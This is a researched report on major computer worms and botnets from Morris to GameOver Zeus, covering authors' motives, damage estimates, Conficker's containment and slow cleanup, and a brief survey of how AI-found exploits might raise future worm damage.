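The review meeting on 8 November recommended a permanent crisis centre, but nobody set one up at the time. Three weeks later an intruder broke into a machine on the military part of the internet, and officials cut the military network's links to the research network, which caused two days of confusion and rumour. Spafford writes that this second incident, so soon after the worm, prompted the Defense Department's research agency to found the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. At first CERT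 covered only two networks, so GAO recommended a body responsible for security across the whole internet.

CERT became a trusted source of information about flaws and repairs, but it had no power over how companies wrote their software. When Orman checked its database in 2003, she found at least 200 reports of buffer overruns, the kind of programming error the worm had exploited in the user-lookup program. Another 50 reports, two of them from 2003, concerned the mail program that the worm had also exploited.

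## Large worm outbreaks from 1999 to 2017: who released them and why

Large worms became common about a decade after Morris released his. Lone hackers probably wrote most of those that appeared between 1999 and 2004. Criminal groups released two more in 2007 and 2008, and the two big outbreaks of 2017 came from North Korea and Russia. Motives are harder to establish. Some authors wanted money and some wanted to do damage, but nobody knows the motives behind nearly a third of the best-known worms.

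### The 17 worms

In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti reviewed the motives behind 17 major worms. They took the worms from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of 21 costly cyberattacks since 1998. An attack qualified if it hit a significant number of companies, roughly ten or more, and if some public source put the damage above $800 million. Halstead and Righetti left out Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, because they doubted it had cost that much.

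Thirteen of the 17 worms date from 1999 to 2004. Nine of those spread mainly by email and generally needed someone to open an attachment or click a link. Estimates of their reach range from 21,000 machines for Mimail to 50 million for ILOVEYOU.

The damage figures that decide which attacks qualify are poor. Johansmeyer warns that the published estimates include almost no information about methods. Where sources disagreed, he used the highest figure, because he wanted to show that even high estimates put cyber risk below what many people claim. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, but the dataset lists $65 billion. Melissa qualified with a figure of more than $1 billion, although the figure in its author's plea agreement was only "more than $80 million", a tenth of the threshold. Many of the largest early figures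 came from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of exaggerating to attract attention.

### What the authors wanted

Halstead and Righetti sorted the worms by the author's ultimate aim.

| Aim | Clear cases | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Mimail, Storm Worm, Conficker, WannaCry (24%) | SoBig, MyDoom (12%) |
| Damage to a chosen target | Yaha, NotPetya (12%) | Code Red, MyDoom (12%) |
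| Widespread damage | None | Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Sasser (24%) |
| Showing off skill | None | ILOVEYOU, Sasser (12%) |
| Unknown | Klez, Nimda, SirCam, Slammer, Swen (29%) | |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some worms appear in two categories. For example, both worms whose authors may have been showing off are also possible cases of widespread damage.

The evidence for these labels varies widely. Yaha is one of the clearest cases. A group called the Indian Snakes released it to retaliate against Pakistani hackers who had defaced Indian websites, and it attacked Pakistani sites. Nobody has identified Mimail's author, so its label is based on what the worm did. It attacked anti-spam organizations, and some versions tried to steal credit card details. Sasser's label is based on what the authorities suspected. Melissa's author said the damage was an accident, which may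 be true, but a defendant would be likely to say that either way.

Halstead and Righetti think the people who wrote the five unexplained worms probably wanted widespread damage or recognition, since they had no obvious way to make money. This inference is weak, because some of the writers could have hoped to profit later from what their worms did. Klez and Swen disabled antivirus software, and Nimda gave attackers control of infected machines. Morris also could not make money from his worm, but he apparently wanted neither damage nor attention.

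Seventeen cases are also too few for precise percentages. Each worm accounts for about six percentage points, so one new confession could change the ranking. Even in a random sample of 17 large worms, four clear financial cases would be compatible with a true share from about 7 to 50 percent. This sample is not random, because it includes only worms with high damage estimates. It leaves out worms that failed to spread widely, harmless experiments, and worms that stole or spied quietly enough to avoid publicity.

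The sample does support the more modest conclusion that when releasing a worm was easy, people with quite different aims did it, and the prospect of serious disruption did not stop them. This is the conclusion Halstead and Righetti mainly need.

### WannaCry: a ransom that raised very little

Worms are hard to control after release, so a worm's effects are poor evidence of what its author wanted. Halstead and Righetti therefore distinguish between harm that the attacker intends, harm that the attacker foresees as a side effect, and accidental harm that the attacker did not foresee. The two worms of 2017 show why this distinction matters.

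WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and used for surveillance. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit and published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw. Many computer owners had still not installed the fix when WannaCry appeared on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June.

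WannaCry encrypted the files on each machine it infected and demanded a ransom. North Korea apparently released it to raise money, with disruption to victims as a foreseen side effect. It infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours, with the number of infections doubling about every 1.2 hours.

Before encrypting anything, each copy checked whether a gibberish web address led to a live page. If it did, the copy left the files alone. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the check and registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. Some machines remained at risk because they could not reach the address. In some cases, internet providers or companies with firewalls may have blocked it, apparently without realizing that it was protecting their users.

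Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there. Halstead and Righetti call the switch accidental, but they also suggest that the group may have wanted some control over the worm's spread. Hutchins suspects, from flaws in the code, that WannaCry got out before it was ready, which would make its release an accident too. The group had left the address for anyone to register, so a defender was able to use the switch first.

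The attack also failed to make much money. The worm's payment addresses received about $250,000, or roughly one dollar per infected machine, and North Korea may never have cashed it out. Victims had little reason to pay, because the attackers could not match a payment to a particular computer. Halstead and Righetti estimate, with low confidence, that the worm caused $1 billion to $4 billion in economic damage, which would be at least 4,000 times what it raised. North Korea has made far more from targeted thefts, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

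### NotPetya: a weapon that left its target country

NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but this was probably a disguise, since victims could not recover their files even if they paid. Russian state hackers built it to damage Ukraine. They broke into M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used, and distributed the worm through it. According to Halstead and Righetti, NotPetya then spread within an organization's network but not between organizations over the internet.

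This design did limit the worm, and about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. But companies' internal networks often cross national borders. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and the worm spread from there to the company's systems worldwide. It came close to wiping all of Maersk's data. One backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

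Most of the measured financial loss fell outside Ukraine. In what Halstead and Righetti consider the best available study, Crosignani and colleagues found $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and about $7.3 billion among their customers. Ukraine's finance minister put his country's loss at 0.5 percent of its annual output, or around $560 million. If both estimates are roughly right, Ukraine bore about 6 percent of the total, although it was the country Russia attacked.

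Both figures are uncertain. A customer's lost sales may have gone to a competitor, in which case the worldwide loss was smaller. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti point out that dollar totals understate the harm to Ukrainians, who were much poorer than most of the other victims. They estimate the worldwide damage at $3 billion to $10 billion.

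They suggest that much of this damage may have been accidental. That seems right for Russian companies, which the worm also hit, but less convincing for firms like Maersk, because anyone who attacked most of the businesses in Ukraine could have expected to reach the local offices of foreign companies. The attackers may well have foreseen some damage to foreign companies but underestimated how much. Halstead and Righetti know of no worm that Russia has released since, and think the damage in Russia may be part of the reason.

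### Why lone hackers' worms became rare

Only four of the 17 worms appeared after 2004, and none of those was the work of a lone hacker. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline mainly to better security, much of which was a response to the worms.

Email filters made it harder for worms to reach new victims. Microsoft introduced a filter in 2003 that was catching more than 90 percent of unwanted mail by 2004. Microsoft also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, and in 2004 it changed the default settings of Windows XP so that far more machines received them. The share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 percent. In the growth-and-removal model, filtering lowered the birth rate, and patching reduced the number of machines that a worm could infect.

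Writing a successful worm also became more work. Researchers estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks and Sasser two person-months. Halstead and Righetti's guesses for WannaCry range from three to 25 person-months, not counting the NSA's work on EternalBlue, the exploit it used. In 2017 EternalBlue alone could give an attacker full control of a machine. Attackers would now probably need to combine three or four exploits to do the same.

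The damage figures are weaker evidence of a decline than Halstead and Righetti suggest. They argue that the estimates are probably too high throughout but say they found no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time, although their own appendix contains one. According to mi2g's figures, the damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while an annual survey of US organizations by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute showed a 1.6-fold rise. If mi2g's estimates were becoming more inflated, they would have pushed more worms from those years over the $800 million threshold.

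Infection counts are better evidence of a decline. At least six of the worms from 1999 to 2004 infected a million or more machines. Storm Worm and Conficker also did in 2007 and 2008, but no later worm on the list has. A worm that infected millions of office computers would be hard to miss, so the decline is probably real.

Attackers' preferences may also have changed. A criminal group that infects machines indiscriminately attracts police attention, may hit victims in the country that shelters it, and has to collect small sums from many people. Conficker's makers reportedly decided that it had become too conspicuous to use. However, botnets like Mozi still spread on their own among unpatched home devices.

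### Powerful exploits as the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to another WannaCry is getting a powerful enough exploit. They call an exploit "elite" if it works without any user action, gives the attacker high-level control and affects more than 10 million systems.

Their best evidence is the timing of the 2017 attacks. The dataset contains no major worms between Conficker and the Shadow Brokers leak, then two within about ten weeks of it. Exploits like those in the leak also take a lot of time or money to acquire. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue, and brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for comparable exploits. In a preliminary count made with the help of an AI model, Halstead and Righetti found no elite exploit in use since 2020 that came from an ordinary lone hacker.

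But this history includes only one big leak, and North Korea and Russia may have used the leaked exploit either because they had none of their own or because they preferred to save theirs for spying. The leak also made EternalBlue available to everyone, yet only two governments turned it into a major destructive worm. An unknown author released another worm, EternalRocks, which used seven of the leaked NSA tools. It had no destructive function, and its author shut it down within weeks after the press noticed it. Either building a major destructive worm was too hard for most hackers even with the exploit, or those who could do it didn't want to. A powerful exploit seems to be the hardest part of a worm to get, but it may not be enough.

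The finding also applies only to worms on well-defended modern computers. Only five of the 17 worms used an elite exploit. ILOVEYOU, which reached more machines than WannaCry and NotPetya combined, relied on people opening an attachment.

To estimate what would happen if AI removed this obstacle, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The first round, in 2025, had 21 respondents, and the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, of whom only four were experts. When first-round respondents imagined that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months, the median expert's estimate of the damage from destructive worms in 2026 rose from $15 billion to $67 billion. The median superforecaster's estimate rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

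Halstead and Righetti think the starting figures are implausibly high, because they estimate that such worms cost an average of about $1 billion a year between 2009 and 2025. The relative increase, roughly three to four and a half times, is more informative than the totals, but it is still based on a few people's opinions about a hypothetical situation.

The survey also predates Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier model managed to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. The median respondents had expected AI to reach the level in the survey's scenario between 2029 and 2032, and Halstead and Righetti now describe those forecasts as conservative. They had not studied Mythos in depth, but they could not rule out that a freely available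 version without safeguards would reach that level. Their estimates also exclude worms that AI agents adapt after release, which *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) examines.

### Slammer's long afterlife

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, attacking Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) calculates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet. APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) gives a total of about 75,000 infected machines and notes that a patch had been available for about six months.

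Slammer contained no code to destroy data or receive commands. It caused damage by flooding networks with traffic, and it disrupted the internet in South Korea for several hours. Its author and motive are still unknown. According to a Kaspersky analyst writing on Securelist, the worm was only 376 bytes long and existed only in a machine's working memory, so it had almost no persistence on any one machine. Yet more than eight years later, the analyst wrote, Slammer still consistently ranked near the top of the company's ratings of network attacks.

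*Take Back Wednesday?* (Ullrich, 2016) reports that in 2003 and 2004 the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors hostile traffic, saw 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day probing for the flaw that Slammer used. By November 2016 it saw about 50. If the decline was steady, the number halved roughly every seventeen months, close to the eighteen months that Asghari and colleagues found for Conficker in the median country.

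Slammer's decline was probably uneven. One reader commented on Shortt's Storm Center diary entry that the worm's traffic had fallen to zero for a week. Another wondered whether Microsoft's takedown of a large spam botnet was responsible, but the takedown came a week after the drop. Nobody in the discussion offered a better explanation.

In the same week that Ullrich counted about 50 sources a day, the security company Check Point detected what it called a "massive surge" in attempted Slammer attacks, 26 percent of them against US networks, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). Such a surge is compatible with Ullrich's low count, because a single infected machine can attempt an enormous number of attacks.

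Like the Morris worm, Slammer disappears when a machine restarts but can return until the owner fixes the flaw. Some owners may not have known they had the vulnerable database, and so would have had little reason to look for a fix. The security company Sophos says many other companies had built a smaller version of the database into their own products, including some antivirus software.

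## Conficker: why containment succeeded and cleanup failed

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, turned millions of computers into a botnet. Within five months, a group of companies and volunteers had cut the worm's authors off from most of those machines, and the authors then stopped using the botnet. Cleanup was far less successful, with nearly a million machines still infected six years later and the worm still spreading in old industrial networks in 2026.

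### How Conficker spread

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw that let an attacker take over a Windows computer across a network without its user doing anything. Conficker began exploiting the flaw four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, quotes measurements from SRI International's monitoring system. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to break into the system. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000 an hour.

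The patch closed this route, but the security company Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. A second version of the worm, released on 29 December, also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords, so it could infect patched machines too. Some owners saved their files to a USB stick, cleaned the computer, and reinfected it when they plugged the stick back in.

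Conficker was also hard to notice and remove. It used little of a machine's capacity, unlike the Morris worm, which people noticed because it overloaded machines. It turned off automatic updates and popular antivirus programs, and it blocked security companies' websites. According to an April 2009 alert archived by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, home users who couldn't reach their security company's website might be infected. In the growth-and-removal model, the extra routes raised the birth rate and these defences lowered the death rate.

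### How infected machines got instructions

Machines in earlier botnets typically contacted a few dozen fixed domains (internet names such as example.com), which defenders had learned to block. Each machine infected with Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domains every day and tried the domains on it. Conficker's authors could calculate the same list in advance and needed to register only one domain to reach the machines, while defenders had to block all 250.

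Researchers soon reconstructed the calculation, so they could register the domains first and point them at sinkholes. But they could not send out an update to delete the worm, the way somebody ended Mozi, because Conficker accepted only files signed with its creators' key.

The authors responded to the blocking with new versions.

| Version | First seen | How infected machines looked for instructions | Defenders' response |
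|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 domains a day under five endings, such as .com | Researchers registered some of them |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 domains a day under eight endings, including China's .cn | The Working Group registered or blocked nearly all of them |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Could also receive updates without contacting a domain | None through the domain system |
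| C | Late February 2009 | 500 domains a day from a list of 50,000 under more than 100 endings, plus a peer-to-peer network | Registries around the world blocked the domains |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Reached version C machines through the peer-to-peer network | None through the domain system |

Version C's longer domain list made more work for defenders but reduced the harm from each domain they missed. A machine with version A or B tried every domain on its list, so one missed domain could reach all such machines that were online that day. A machine with version C tried only 500 of 50,000 domains. If it picked them at random, one missed domain would reach about 1 percent of version C machines, and the worm's authors would have needed a missed domain every day for about 69 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.01) to reach half of them. An incomplete block was therefore still useful. Some defenders suspected that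 the list was a decoy to keep them busy while the worm's authors relied on the peer-to-peer network.

### The Conficker Working Group

Defenders had already seen this kind of blocking fail. In November 2008, the security company FireEye registered the domains that Srizbi, a spam botnet, was about to contact. This kept the botnet's operators out for about two weeks, but FireEye could not afford to continue, and the operators regained control.

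The early effort against Conficker was heading the same way. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives a chronology from inside ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system. The company Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker domains a day at its own expense, and on 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN for help with the cost. Several other companies contributed, but the work still depended largely on one person.

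The Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks botnets, set up a mailing list the same day. Microsoft also approached Neustar, which ran the .biz registry, the master list of domains ending in .biz. Neustar's Rodney Joffe asked ICANN to waive its registration fees for Conficker domains. ICANN agreed, although it had never received such a request.

On 3 February, many of the people involved were in Atlanta for a conference on the security of the domain name system. Staff from ICANN, Microsoft and the FBI met there with researchers and the three companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Together, those companies could block every version A domain. Blocking version B's domains also required China's cooperation, which the group expected to be difficult to get. The Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked the .cn domains, reportedly including some that already had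 owners.

Microsoft announced the group on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's creators. By then the group had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

Version C would start contacting its longer list of domains on 1 April, so the group had less than three weeks to recruit registries from more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to reach them all in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. It sent each registry a list of the domains to block and an explanation of the threat. Some registries wanted a court order first, although even a day's delay could leave that day's domains open. One accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority eventually cooperated. The Rendon Group states that the working group blocked every domain on 1 April, but it also reports that a few registries had legal objections, and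 the two claims are hard to reconcile.

News outlets had predicted a disaster for that day, but nothing happened. The group had told journalists that no major event was planned. The Guardian's *How the Great Conficker Panic Hacked into Human Credulity* pointed out that the worm's creators could have updated it on any day, and they did so a week later.

The US government contributed little directly. Its computer emergency team joined the group's mailing list only in mid-March, and one member of the group described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". But the government funded SRI's research, and the group depended on SRI's quick analysis of version C.

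### What the effort cost

Fee waivers kept expenses down, so what the group mainly had to supply was labour. Many members had full-time jobs and did this at night and on weekends. Every day somebody had to generate the list, pass it on and check whether any of the domains already belonged to a real website. One domain on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and requests from millions of infected machines could have overwhelmed its site. The airline pointed the domain at one of the group's sinkholes. The group also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake and restored them when the owners complained.

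The Rendon Group puts the total effort at "hundreds of man-hours", which looks far too low for daily work over many months by a group with 300 people on its mailing list. The registries also paid for their own staff time, and by the end of 2009 some said they would stop blocking version C domains. One member thought the effort had another drawback, because Zeus, a program that stole banking details, had spread while everybody was working on Conficker.

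Tired volunteers made mistakes. Some machines moved to version C on 5 March, and more followed after they missed one domain on 10 March and another on 17 March. (The Rendon Group also gives the number of missed domains as three, perhaps because it counts 5 March.) Altogether, the worm's creators moved nearly a million machines to version C.

### The group's verdict

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group, and all but one considered the working group at least a qualified success at keeping Conficker's authors from using the botnet for a major attack. Those who regarded cleanup as a goal called it an "absolute failure" or something similar. The members were judging their own work and also reviewed the draft report, but their bluntness about cleanup makes their favourable judgment of containment more believable.

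The Conficker Working Group cut the worm's authors off from the machines with versions A and B, which made up the larger part of the botnet, but not from those with version C. On 7 April, the authors used the peer-to-peer network to send version E to the version C machines. Version E installed a spam program and fake antivirus software, then deleted itself on 3 May. Several members also admitted that a determined author would have found another domain the group had missed. The authors released nothing after version E, so the containment was never tested against a sustained attempt to break it.

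Sinkholes recorded more than a million addresses with version C in April 2009 and 300,000 to 400,000 in early December, so the number halved about every five months. Versions A and B stayed at around 6 million addresses. The most likely reason for the difference is that version C did not infect new machines. Piscitello lists it as spreading in the same ways as version B, but the Rendon Group's table lists only ways for it to receive updates, and the CISA alert describes the April version as "resuming" attacks on unpatched machines. If so, cleanup did remove infections, but versions A and B infected new machines as fast as they lost old ones.

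Symantec estimated in May 2009 that Conficker was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including machines that had caught it before. If the botnet had about 6 million machines and was not shrinking, owners were cleaning at most 50,000 a day, or 0.8 percent of the botnet. The average infection would then last at least 120 days, compared with two days for Mozi.

The group had few ways to speed up the cleanup. It did not set up a subgroup for cleanup until after 1 April, and it had no authority over anyone's computer. Blocking domains required cooperation from about a hundred registries, whereas cleanup required it from millions of computer owners, many of whom did not know their machines were infected. Internet providers could identify those owners, but members contacted providers through personal acquaintances rather than systematically. Joffe complained that laws against running programs on other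 people's computers without permission also stopped defenders from releasing a program to disable the worm. Some members thought full cleanup had never been realistic.

### Cleanup over the next six years

Conficker became unusually useful for research after its creators abandoned it, because any later decline in infections would reflect cleanup and the replacement of old machines, with no operator working to counter them. Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries. They excluded India, where many customers shared addresses, and Malaysia, where the records had long gaps.

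Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, long after the patch and the removal tools were available. In the median country, they then fell by 0.9 percent a week, which gives the halving time of about eighteen months (ln 2 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 77 weeks). Halving took more than two and a half years in the slowest countries, where infections fell by about 0.5 percent a week, and less than a year in the fastest. A median country that peaked at the end of 2010 would still have had about a sixth of its peak infections in September 2014.

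These halving times all come from the average number of addresses per hour. Counts over longer periods are not comparable. For example, the sinkhole recorded 12 million different addresses in six weeks at the end of 2014, although Asghari and colleagues estimated that fewer than a million machines were still infected.

At the peak, the hourly count of infections ranged from 0.01 percent of broadband subscribers in some countries to more than 1 percent in others, partly because some countries used more of the vulnerable versions of Windows. Software piracy and a standard index of information technology development together explained 78 percent of the variation that remained after adjusting for this. Countries with high piracy had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with low piracy. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned off updates for fear that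 one would disable their copy, although Microsoft said it supplied security updates to unlicensed copies too.

Asghari and colleagues were much less able to explain how fast countries cleaned up. They conclude that these national conditions influenced both spread and cleanup, but their strong results concern only the peak. Cleanup correlated only weakly (0.26) with how quickly people replaced Windows XP and Vista. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of those systems did, so owners of infected machines were apparently slower than average to upgrade.

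National anti-botnet programmes made no visible difference. Countries such as Germany, Japan and Australia had centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and offered those customers help, but their cleanup rates were statistically indistinguishable from those of other countries (p = 0.54). Only a handful of countries had such a programme, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. Finland, which had been notifying owners since 2005, had consistently low infection rates, though one country is not enough to show that notification was the reason.

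Successful containment may have slowed cleanup. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed Conficker data to internet providers, but Asghari and colleagues suspect that some providers ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. They think this was a mistake, because a machine that still has Conficker is probably open to other infections. Over six weeks, 15 percent of the addresses infected with a newer botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in Conficker's records, although the overlap was only 6 percent when the records were compared day by day. Two North American providers reported that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines.

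### Why the authors stopped

Version A avoided machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, which led some researchers to suspect that its creators lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. Others thought a government had built Conficker as a weapon, or that it was a decoy to distract defenders from more profitable botnets.

The fake antivirus software in version E is the best direct evidence that Conficker's authors wanted money, though they may have rented the botnet to another group. In June 2011, Krebs on Security reported that Ukraine's security service had seized computers and cash from a gang suspected of using Conficker to spread such software and steal banking details.

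Conficker's earnings are unknown. Asghari and colleagues write that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus program it installed, and they link it to a $72 million fraud ring. But according to Dark Reading's *Two Fake AV Rings Busted By FBI In 'Operation Trident Tribunal'*, the ring had about 960,000 victims and reached people through web pages that showed fake virus scans. The FBI had not confirmed that its case was the same as the Ukrainian one. The million buyers are therefore probably the ring's total, and Conficker may have supplied only some of them.

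*Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarizes an explanation by the journalist Mark Bowden, who drew on a 2015 article in a restricted-circulation US government journal. Bowden wrote that most experts now believe Ukrainian criminals built Conficker as a platform for theft and were surprised by its growth. It attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use".

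This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit perfectly. Conficker's authors released version E less than a week after the panic over 1 April, so publicity did not stop them from trying to make some money, though it may have deterred them from anything bigger. The effect of publicity is also hard to separate from that of blocking, since the Working Group was responsible for much of both. A decade after the outbreak, F-Secure's *What we've learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery* still described the case as unsolved.

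### Conficker in 2026

The latest dated worldwide estimate is from 2019, when Bekker reported that as many as 500,000 machines might still be infected. If the nearly one million infections of 2014 had kept falling at the median country's rate, only about 110,000 would have been left by then. Bekker does not explain the basis for the estimate, so the gap may come from a different way of counting. The decline may also have slowed because the remaining machines were harder to clean up. Dark Reading's *Conficker* gives Trend Micro's detections as about 290,000 in 2015, 300,000 in 2016 and 330,000 in 2017. These are infection attempts that Trend Micro's software blocked, not infected machines, but they did not decline.

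Some of the remaining infections are in factories and other industrial sites. In *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, Carhart and Hoff (2026) describe cases from their work at Dragos, an industrial security company that sells network monitoring. Companies often discover Conficker when they first monitor their industrial networks. It has no operator, but it still copies itself, uses up memory and can make old computers unstable. In *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), Carhart adds that it is not uncommon to find 10 to 70 different worms in such a network. Dragos's clients are not a random sample of industry, so these cases show that Conficker persists but not how widespread it is.

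Home users who left their machines infected usually did not know about the infection or had ignored a warning. Carhart and Hoff argue that industrial owners, by contrast, often have good reasons to leave old machines alone. A refinery may still run a control system from 2003 because replacing it would require a long shutdown and could cost millions. Patches may need the manufacturer's approval and a production stop, which happens once or twice a year, if at all. Even after a successful cleanup, a contractor's laptop or USB stick can bring the worm back.

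Removing Conficker can also be riskier than leaving it in place for a while. Ordinary security scans can crash old industrial equipment, and a badly planned cleanup can halt production or endanger workers. Carhart and Hoff therefore give owners three options: clean up at once, wait for a planned shutdown, or leave the worm in place while formally accepting the risk and monitoring the infected machines.

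## GameOver Zeus and Sality: botnets without a central server

The Conficker Working Group could block the worm's domains, but not the peer-to-peer network that its developers had added as a second channel. Other criminals made a peer-to-peer network their main channel. Researchers who compared these botnets in 2013 found GameOver Zeus and Sality especially hard to disrupt. GameOver Zeus lasted less than three years, while Sality's peer-to-peer network lasted eighteen. The difference probably had more to do with how much money each botnet stole than with its design.

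### How orders travel without a server

Each machine in a peer-to-peer botnet keeps a list of other infected machines, called a peer list. It regularly contacts some of them to check that they still respond and to request new addresses and orders. The operator sends an order to a few machines, which pass it on to others, so there is no central server to seize.

Cleaning machines one at a time barely disturbs such a network. Suppose each machine lists 50 others and owners clean a random 90 percent of the infected machines. The chance that a remaining infected machine has lost all its contacts is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. Nearly all the remaining machines still have at least one working peer and can get replacement addresses from it.

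The weak point is the peer list. As Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) point out in *SoK*, the machines have to cooperate with peers whose identity they cannot check. Checking would require a central authority, which would bring back the single point of failure the operator wanted to avoid. Defenders can therefore join the network posing as infected machines and spread false addresses until the real bots' peer lists contain only the defenders' sinkhole. They could also break the network into isolated pieces, but Rossow and colleagues prefer a sinkhole because it records which machines need cleaning.

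Orders are better protected than peer lists because an operator can sign them, as Conficker's developers did, and every machine can check the signature by itself. The botnet built by the Storm Worm of 2007 used unsigned orders, and in 2008 researchers showed that anyone could run programs on its machines. By November 2012, every active peer-to-peer botnet that Rossow and colleagues examined used signed orders.

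As with Conficker, defenders who cut the machines off from their operator still cannot order the malware to delete itself. They might be able to remove it by exploiting a flaw in its code, but Rossow and colleagues noted that people considered this unethical because it could damage the owners' computers.

### How resilient the networks proved

Rossow and colleagues measured all eleven peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012. They ran a crawler, which requests part of the peer list from each machine it can reach and then contacts the machines listed. For seven of the botnets they also ran a sensor, which joins the network and waits for infected machines to contact it. Routers and firewalls block incoming connections to most infected machines, so a crawler cannot reach them, but those machines can still connect to a sensor.

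In 24 hours, the crawlers found about 24,000 addresses for Sality, which consisted of two separate networks, and the sensors found about 1.0 million. For GameOver Zeus, the crawlers found about 64,000 and the sensors about 193,000. GameOver Zeus also gave each machine a fixed identifier, so the address count can be checked. The sensor logged about 140,000 identifiers that day, which means the address count was about 38 percent too high, close to the 36.5 percent excess for Torpig.

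Rossow and colleagues also tested ways of disrupting the live botnets. They found serious weaknesses in Kelihos and ZeroAccess but judged GameOver Zeus and Sality "highly resilient" to sinkholes. If GameOver Zeus machines went a week without an update, they could turn to a calculated list of domains, much as Conficker's did. Defenders would therefore have to block the domains and take over the peer-to-peer network at the same time. Sality had no such backup, but its machines favoured peers that had responded reliably, which made established contacts hard to displace.

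A botnet's lifespan did not depend only on how resilient its design was. ZeroAccess was fairly easy to sinkhole in principle, yet it was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets at the time. Kelihos survived as a series of new networks. Defenders sinkholed its first version in September 2011 and its second in March 2012, and a third was running by November 2012. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes how defenders later took over the fifth version, which had an estimated 50,000 to 75,000 machines. They spread false peer lists until the machines could communicate only with a police sinkhole.

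### The 2014 operation against GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus appeared around September 2011. It was a peer-to-peer version of Zeus, the program that stole bank details and had spread while defenders were busy with Conficker. Its operators used the stolen details to wire money to accounts abroad. The FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. Researchers estimated that the botnet had infected 500,000 to 1 million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States.

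The botnet also distributed Cryptolocker, which encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom for the key, sometimes $700 or more. By one estimate, victims paid over $27 million in its first two months, more than 100 times what WannaCry raised.

Defenders began the operation in late May 2014, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The US government, which had contributed little to the fight against Conficker, led the operation. Police forces from more than ten countries, including Ukraine, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, took part. The security companies Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike supplied technical help. Microsoft, Neustar and Shadowserver, which had worked against Conficker, also helped.

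A federal court in Pittsburgh issued civil and criminal orders for the operation. These allowed the government to redirect the infected machines' requests to substitute servers, and the FBI to record the machines' addresses. The FBI could pass the addresses to the government's computer emergency team, which would share them with other countries and with companies that could help owners clean up their machines. The U.S. Department of Justice said law enforcement never looked at the contents of victims' computers.

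Prosecutors also charged Evgeniy Bogachev, of Anapa in Russia, with conspiracy, hacking, fraud and money laundering for allegedly administering the botnet. They described him as a leader of a gang based in Russia and Ukraine.

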